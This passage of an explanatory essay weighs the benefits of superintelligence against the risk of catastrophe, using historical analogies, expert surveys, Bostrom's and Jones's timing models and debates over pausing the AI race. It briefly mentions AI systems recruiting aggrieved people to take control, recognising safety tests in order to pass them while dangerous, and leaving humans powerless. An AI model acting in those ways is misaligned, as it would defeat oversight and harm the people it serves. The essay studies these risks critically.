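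Outside evaluators could help with that, since they might notice something employees had missed or preferred to ignore, but they can only report what they find. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally, through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. If that process took six months and the models improved every few weeks, officials would be ruling on a system the company had already replaced.

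### Merging with machines

OpenAI's limits would loosen as human abilities grew, so making people smarter would be one way to keep control of smarter machines. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who advises a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, expects people to merge with AI. In Fortune, he describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". On this view, people would be part of the superintelligence, so they wouldn't need to control it as something separate.

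Merging with AI would not remove the need for alignment. A badly aligned system inside someone's head could influence her thoughts directly, and she might mistake its aims for her own. The implant's maker, or a hacker, might be able to change her judgement with a software update. The first people to merge would also have much the same advantage over everyone else as a superintelligence would.

The human brain could also slow down a person who had merged with a machine. If the brain had to approve every important decision, the merged person would fall behind an AI that needed no approval. If it didn't, the machine part would make the decisions, and the person would have no more control over it than a minister who signs whatever her AI drafts.

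The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that, after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", in a passage that Fortune reprints. People who enhanced themselves might therefore end their own lives without knowing it. Suppose a woman replaces her memory at 40, her judgement at 50 and her emotions at 60. The resulting being may remember her wedding perfectly but want none of the things she wanted.

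One reply is that people change enormously between five and fifty, and no one thinks the child has died. But a child changes slowly, and most of her brain stays in place. Nobody knows how much a person could replace, or how quickly, before she stopped being the same person. Asking her afterwards wouldn't settle it, because a new person with all her memories would also believe she had survived.

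## What history and expert forecasts can show about the outcome

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so predictions about its effects rest on comparisons with the past and on experts' judgement. Optimists usually compare AI with electricity or the Industrial Revolution. Pessimists compare humanity with horses after engines replaced them, peoples facing stronger invaders, or apes after the rise of humans.

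### Machines that made people richer

Electricity, like AI, is useful to nearly every industry, but power stations don't make decisions, design better power stations or resist being switched off. The comparison therefore suits AI used as a tool, and becomes less useful as AI systems start to act on their own.

The Industrial Revolution is a closer match, because machines took over work that many people had lived by. Those workers' descendants became far richer, but the workers themselves gained little for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. A girl who entered a cotton mill at ten in 1790 would have been sixty before wages began to rise quickly. Gregory Clark, another economic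 historian, thinks wages started rising sooner, so the wait may have been shorter.

Wages caught up partly because the new mills, railways and offices needed workers. Amodei expects that an economy with powerful AI eventually won't.

### Horses after the engine

Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them elsewhere, because trains brought more goods to the stations and horses had to haul them away. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and peaked at about 26 million around the First World War. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over essentially all of the horse's work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which a horse could have kept working, but that wage no longer covered the cost of its feed.

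The decline of horses is a good reply to the argument that people will always find new work because they always have. Sixty years of rising demand didn't protect horses from a machine that could replace them completely. But people can vote, and they can own the machines and tax them. Horses could do none of this, and their owners decided how many to breed. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about wages than about survival, unless people first lose their property and political influence, as Kulveit fears.

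### Conquered peoples and other apes

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. The Aztecs had little way of knowing what the strangers wanted or could do. Smallpox helped the Spaniards, and so did tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule. These allies make the conquest a closer analogy for superintelligence, since an AI system could also recruit people with grievances. But the analogy fails because the Aztecs had not built the Spaniards, trained them, or studied them for years before they landed, as people can with AI systems before releasing them.

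Some weaker peoples kept their independence by adopting the stronger side's technology. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army in 1896, and Japan industrialised within about fifty years of American warships forcing open its ports. People facing a superintelligence could do the same only by relying on superintelligence, the technology they feared.

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas illustrates a different danger, that a stronger species can harm a weaker one without hating it. But gorillas had no part in shaping human aims, whereas developers have at least some influence over the aims of AI systems. Mountain gorillas have also recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because people decided to protect them. Amodei and MIRI both accept that a weaker species' fate depends on the stronger one's aims, but the gorillas' history doesn't show what a superintelligence's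 aims would be.

Comparisons like these can disprove a claim that something always happens, but they can't be used to estimate a probability, because nobody knows how to choose which ones to count.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered most of them $50, and got 2,778 responses. They told respondents to assume that unaided machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of extremely bad.

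About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Among those who leaned towards a good outcome, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who leaned towards a bad outcome gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The same answers can therefore accurately be summarised as showing that most AI researchers are optimistic or that most see a real risk of disaster.

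*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier, smaller survey in which experts were more pessimistic. Asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, four groups gave about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. That figure includes outcomes less severe than extinction, so the difference between the surveys doesn't show that fear of extinction has declined.

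Researchers may have become more cautious about the speed of AI progress. In 2023, 35% told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys used different questions, so the change in opinion could be smaller than it looks.

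### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. It also surveys the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with only 42% of the public.

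Panellists also rated how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% that it would rank with agriculture and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. These ratings measure importance rather than benefit, and an important change can be harmful, as the rise of humans was for other apes.

In later rounds the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which comes close to superintelligence. The table combines the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

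| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The forecast benefits and dangers are both larger if progress is rapid, but the benefits are still far smaller than those Amodei describes. He imagines lifespans of about 150 years within a decade or so of powerful AI, while the median expert expects an American life expectancy of 95 at the end of the century. Experts also expect rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, which is more than twice the recent rate but far below explosive growth. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would greatly reduce diseases that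 persist because of poverty and poor health systems.

The forecasters expected hardly any gain in happiness. People worldwide now rate their lives at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most groups' median forecasts reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. The average barely moved during the financial crisis and the pandemic, so the forecasters may have just assumed it would stay stable rather than worked out what superintelligence would do to it.

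### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can produce very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 5% for the first and 10% for the second.

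Forecast dates vary just as much. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, most of that 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

The most extreme case comes from an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) reports that people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The respondents were college graduates, not AI experts, and the examples may have lowered the second group's answers as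 much as the percentage format raised the first group's. Still, people who answer 5% may often mean that they think extinction is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

Organisers can also misread the answers. Panellists estimated what share of them would later choose each scenario, and in its first report on the panel, the institute treated those shares as the scenarios' probabilities. But a panellist who is sure that 30% will choose rapid progress expects that scenario to lose the vote, and so isn't giving it a 30% chance. The institute revised the report after critics objected, according to a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

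### Who answers, and how often they are right

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the group behind the survey defends it, gives good reasons to doubt that this bias explains the results. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. Another survey of AI researchers, with over 4,000 responses, had a lower response rate of 4%.

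The choice of whom to ask can affect the estimate far more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a talk at Harvard gave an average risk of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

Forecasters' record on AI is short and not very good. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that within 27 years AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 60%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

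The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so the results don't justify automatically deferring to either group. Both groups badly underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

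These errors suggest that AI's abilities may again arrive sooner than the panels expect. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, where trials take time, and almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would treat people well. Recent news can also change forecasts a lot. Way Into AI reports that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, moved its dates later during 2025, then much earlier by November 2026. It now forecasts that AI will beat top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

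Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed reasonable to him, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among people who know the technology, but they don't give much support to any particular estimate.

### Who gains from hope and fear

Company leaders' forecasts get more attention than any panel's. According to Tech Brew (2025), the organisers of one survey of AI researchers complained that the range of opinion was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". These leaders have a lot to gain from their forecasts. Promises of cures attract investors, and warnings can also make a company's product sound powerful or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

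When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed, and many people suspected a business ploy. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reply in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that these executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

Suppose, for example, that a roofer tells a homeowner her roof leaks, and about 20% of roofs like hers do. If he reports a leak in 90% of leaking roofs and 10% of sound ones, his report raises the chance that her roof leaks to 69%. If he tells every customer that the roof leaks, his report gives her no information, and the chance stays at 20% rather than falling to zero, even though he wants the work. If he shows her wet rafters, she doesn't need to trust him.

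Any biologist can examine Amodei's reasoning about biology. But readers have to trust Altman's promise to keep power widely spread and the companies' figures from tests that outsiders can't repeat, so the motives behind these claims matter a great deal.

Critics have motives too. MIRI depends on donors who think the danger is great, and its leaders have a book to sell. LeCun's doubts about language models suit the company he founded to build an alternative. People who resign in protest may want to clear their consciences. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that the longer someone has worked on a technology, the harder it is to tell whether they object on principle or want absolution.

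Statements are better evidence of sincerity when the speaker stands to lose something by making them. Jacob Coxon gave up a research job at Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denied that such fears were marketing and wrote that many executives tone them down in public. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed in July, calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Many of the signatories probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, though the statement calls only for the means to slow down and commits nobody to using them. It's hard to believe that so many people are all pretending, but they could all be sincere and still be wrong.

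### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Americans are also hopeful about what AI will do for science, and in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) they preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

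In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Ipsos's survey of 32 countries, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

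These polls can't settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but they are evidence about whether the public consents to the risk. People have a right to a say in that, just as families downstream of a dam have a right to say whether they will live below it, even though engineers can best judge whether it will hold. A higher estimate of the danger doesn't fully explain the public's unease. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%, yet the experts still viewed the technology more favorably.

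Voters in one country also can't consent on behalf of people in others. If Americans voted to accept the risk of superintelligence, people in Kenya would face much the same danger without having had a vote.

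## How to weigh large benefits against a chance of catastrophe

Even if everyone agreed on the chance of disaster, they would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth it. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have 1,000 with superintelligence. Suppose also that superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone as soon as somebody builds it. Building it at once then raises their expected remaining life as long as:

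(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 40

Building superintelligence raises life expectancy whenever *p*, the risk of catastrophe, is below 96%. At a risk of 90%, everyone has a one-in-ten chance of living 1,000 years, an average of 100 years, compared with 40 without it. Few people would take that bet, so the calculation probably leaves out something they care about. It counts a person's 900th year as worth as much as her 50th. It also assumes that waiting would not lower the risk, and leaves out people who don't exist yet. The 1,000-year figure is itself a guess. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

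| Assumption | Building at once beats never building if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| None changed | 96% |
| A life 25 times as long is worth only five times as much | 80% |
| Success brings 120 more years, close to Amodei's lifespan of 150 | 67% |
| People value each year 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| Success brings 50 more years | 20% |

The last row is closest to the expert forecasts, in which rapid progress adds about ten years to American life expectancy by 2100.

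These thresholds all compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also build it later. Suppose the risk is 20% today, so that building now gives an average of 800 years of life, and 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%, waiting is better because it raises the average to 843 years. If the same improvement takes ten years, waiting is worse because so many people die before superintelligence arrives that the average falls to 749. A risk far below 96% can therefore still be too high to accept today if waiting would reduce it quickly enough.

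### The best time to build

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

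Bostrom's simplest model is the sum above, with 1,400 years in place of 1,000. That is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and it raises the threshold to 97%. He then adds safety work that reduces the risk over time. The best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of building now, *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast safety work shrinks the risk. If the formula gives zero or less, building at once is best. The table applies the formula to a risk that falls each year by 1%, 10% or 50% of its current level.

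| Risk now | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build at once | Build at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Build at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Build at once | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.8 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. If safety hardly improves, people gain little by waiting, and if it improves quickly they don't need to wait long.

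Disturbingly, the formula also implies that any worthwhile wait should end at the same level of risk, however high the risk was to begin with. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should go ahead once the chance of extinction is down to 19%, because another year of safety work would then save about as many people as would die of other causes in the meantime.

That figure assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which is unrealistically high. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's 170,000 a day come to only 62 million, or about 0.75% of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young, so few would die during a short delay. At the actual death rate, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6%, and the best delay for a 20% risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. That delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because people now alive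 will die at a higher rate as they age, but Bostrom's finding that modest delays are usually best still looks much weaker.

Bostrom's more elaborate models distinguish between waiting before anyone can build superintelligence and waiting afterwards. Once researchers have the actual system, they can learn much more about safety by studying it and using its abilities. Bostrom expects rapid safety gains in the first weeks or months, then slower ones. He therefore often finds it best to pause for a few months or years at that stage, and sometimes to hurry to reach it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on the system being safe to study, which MIRI doubts.

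The best delay also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want superintelligence sooner. An early breakthrough against ageing would favour a longer delay. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that death rates from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. So if Suleyman is right that narrower AI can deliver most of the medical benefits, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

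Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy, partly because a pause could go wrong in practice. An exemption for national security might push the work into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large training runs were stopped, so AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

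Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted them and reached a very different conclusion. He estimated that our supercluster, a huge group of neighbouring galaxies, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those numbers, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

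By this reasoning, avoiding extinction matters more than haste, because extinction loses the whole future, while a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by that much would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

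Suppose that waiting fifty years would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. Most people now alive would die before superintelligence arrived, so the delay would be very bad for them. Someone who gives future people equal weight would easily choose to wait. The two sisters who agreed on every fact about superintelligence could therefore both quote Bostrom. The dying elder sister could quote his 2026 work against the delay, and the younger could quote his 2003 work in favor of it.

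The 2003 argument can justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. By its reasoning, cutting the risk by one in a million would justify a thousand-year delay, during which dozens of generations would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. Many people would think this gives far too little weight to those already alive. But ignoring future people entirely is also hard to accept, since most parents would object to a plan that gave them long lives but left no world for their great-grandchildren.

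Giving great weight to future people doesn't support a permanent ban either. Without very advanced technology nobody would settle the stars, so a pause that never ended could waste nearly as much as extinction. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause is likely to become permanent, because it would scare off investors and the current momentum would be hard to recover. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable. A pause with a 4% chance of never ending would still be worthwhile by this reasoning if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

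### How much risk extra income is worth

Bostrom's models depend mostly on longer lives. Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links, began with money in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published in 2024. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability δ of ending humanity in each year of use. People should keep using it as long as:

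δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *c* is what a person consumes in a year, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss from using AI for one more year, and the right side is the gain. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1%, they should keep using AI until *v* reaches 10.

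How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

| γ | How long to use AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
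|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss exceeds the gain even at today's income, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off.

When γ is 2, well-being also has a ceiling, and the average American is already six sevenths of the way from death to that ceiling. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. So the kind of explosive growth Davidson and his colleagues model could make people vastly richer without justifying a large risk.

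Longer lives change this result because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. A person with two cars has little use for a third, but she may want her eightieth year as much as her fortieth. If people value every year equally, doubling the years they have left would be worth a risk of death of up to 50%, even if they got no richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances. But clinical trials take time, so people might take the risk years before they knew whether the cures would come.

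The same formula gives different answers for rich and poor people. If γ is 2 and the risk is 2% a year, the average American should refuse to use AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it, because extra income would help him more. This assumes he would get his share of the growth, and the clerk in Nairobi might not.

### Risks that nobody agreed to take

The patient in Bostrom's heart surgery analogy can refuse the operation, but a company that builds superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked and many of whom are children. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks". A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would double the patient's life expectancy. By the same principle, a company doesn't have permission to gamble with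 everyone's life just because the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

People impose some risks on one another without asking. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and a society that required each pedestrian's consent would have no cars. But the danger from one driver is tiny, and voters can change the traffic laws. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is a far greater danger, and nobody would be left to change the rules if it happened.

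Supporters of building superintelligence can reply that people will also die because of delay, and that the dying sister never agreed to forgo her cure. She has a strong claim to be heard, but most people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to save her, so the two harms aren't equivalent. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, so the most anyone could ask for is a decision by institutions that represent them. The objection therefore counts much more strongly against a company deciding alone than against building superintelligence with the agreement of many countries.

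### Probabilities that nobody knows

In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the best length of time to use AI from 40 years to zero, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two. One could conclude that these estimates are too uncertain to calculate with, and that doing so only makes a guess look scientific.

It would be a mistake to trust the exact results, and in his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But governments that refuse to calculate still have to allow superintelligence or ban it, and either choice depends on some view of the risk. Rough calculations can also show which decisions are easy. For example, a year's delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would be worth it whether or not future people count, while a cut of a tenth of a point would justify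 the delay only if they do.

Uncertainty is a good reason to learn more before doing something irreversible. In one of Bostrom's models, developers keep testing a system and launch it only when the results are good enough, so dangerous systems tend to be launched later. The tests in his model are crude, though, and a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times in five. Real tests could be even less reliable if systems recognised them, as MIRI fears.

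### Comfort without power

These calculations also need a value for futures in which people survive but no longer make the decisions. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only extinction as catastrophe. If a superintelligence took control and kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years, that would count as a success under his formula. His broader 2003 definition of existential risk could include such a future, as could Kulveit's.

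Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 40% chance of leaving people comfortable but powerless, and that safety work reduces both by 10% a year. Someone who would be content with a comfortable, powerless life would enter a risk of 10% in Bostrom's formula and should want to build at once, while someone who considers such a life no better than death would enter 50% and should wait nine years. Most people are probably somewhere in between, but they can't determine by experiment where they ought to be. People who have never had much say in how their country is run may also see less to lose in becoming powerless than a senator does.

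### If someone else will build it anyway

The calculations so far treat humanity as a single decision-maker. But a company may think that superintelligence is coming whatever it does, and that it can only affect who builds it. Suppose a careful company would build it with a 10% risk of extinction and a careless rival with a 30% risk. If the careful company quits, the danger falls only if the rival's chance of going on to build it is below one in three. If competition rushes the careful company and raises its own risk to 20%, quitting helps as long as that chance is below two in three. The company's argument for continuing therefore depends on how much safer it really is than its rival, and every company has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one.

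Scott Alexander defends a version of this argument in *Against SURA* (2026). He uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop and their employees should resign, whatever their rivals do. His first choice, Plan A, is a decades-long global pause. If that fails, his Plan C is for the most careful companies to stay ahead, pause together just before superintelligence, and use their lead to work on alignment. They would release their system at the last moment before a less careful rival caught up. He fears that SURA would give up this fallback and do little to make a global pause more likely. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He thinks companies need a lead to be able to take precautions, and that if the leaders stopped now, those behind would catch up and take more risks.

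The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals don't follow. The company would give up much less than if it quit for good, though if it had a six-month lead and waited three months for an answer, it would lose half of that lead. Irving admits that such a pause might still be hard to get, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really stopping, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is a small step in this direction.

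In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen and that the world should also prepare for failure. But he doubts that seeking a pause conflicts with preparing for failure as much as Alexander thinks. A researcher who resigns and explains why may make a global pause more likely, and may also slow progress enough to give the remaining companies more time.

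Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he writes that it amounts to saying that we are the good guys and should therefore build the dangerous thing first. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. If every company that thought itself careful followed Plan C, they would all race to be ahead, whereas if every company followed Irving's plan, they would all stop.

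Alexander answered that he would also prefer a mutual pause, but that the better side shouldn't surrender when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Pace instead compares joining the race to a group of citizens planning to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels do, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens for their good intentions.

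The right comparison depends on the size of the risk, which Alexander and his critics disagree about. A superintelligence could kill the people it was meant to protect, whereas Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to kill every Ukrainian. If a careful company could keep that risk to 1%, its position would be more like Ukraine's, but at 30% it would be more like the second group of plotters'.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Suppose a government values the present situation at 100, having the only superintelligence at 110, and extinction at zero. If building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, breaking an agreement not to build it has an expected value of 88, so the government should keep the agreement as long as it trusts the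 other side to do the same. If the risk is 5%, breaking the agreement has an expected value of 104.5, which is more than the 100 from keeping it. A government that thinks the danger is small will therefore be harder to hold to a treaty.

Trust would still require a way to detect cheating. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a plan by a Berkeley-led group of researchers, who think a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders want one and can detect violations in time. Factories would stop making chips that can train more powerful models, and countries would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones. The new chips would run approved models quickly but be of little practical use for training frontier models, even if somebody stole them. People could keep using existing AI while governments decided whether to go further.
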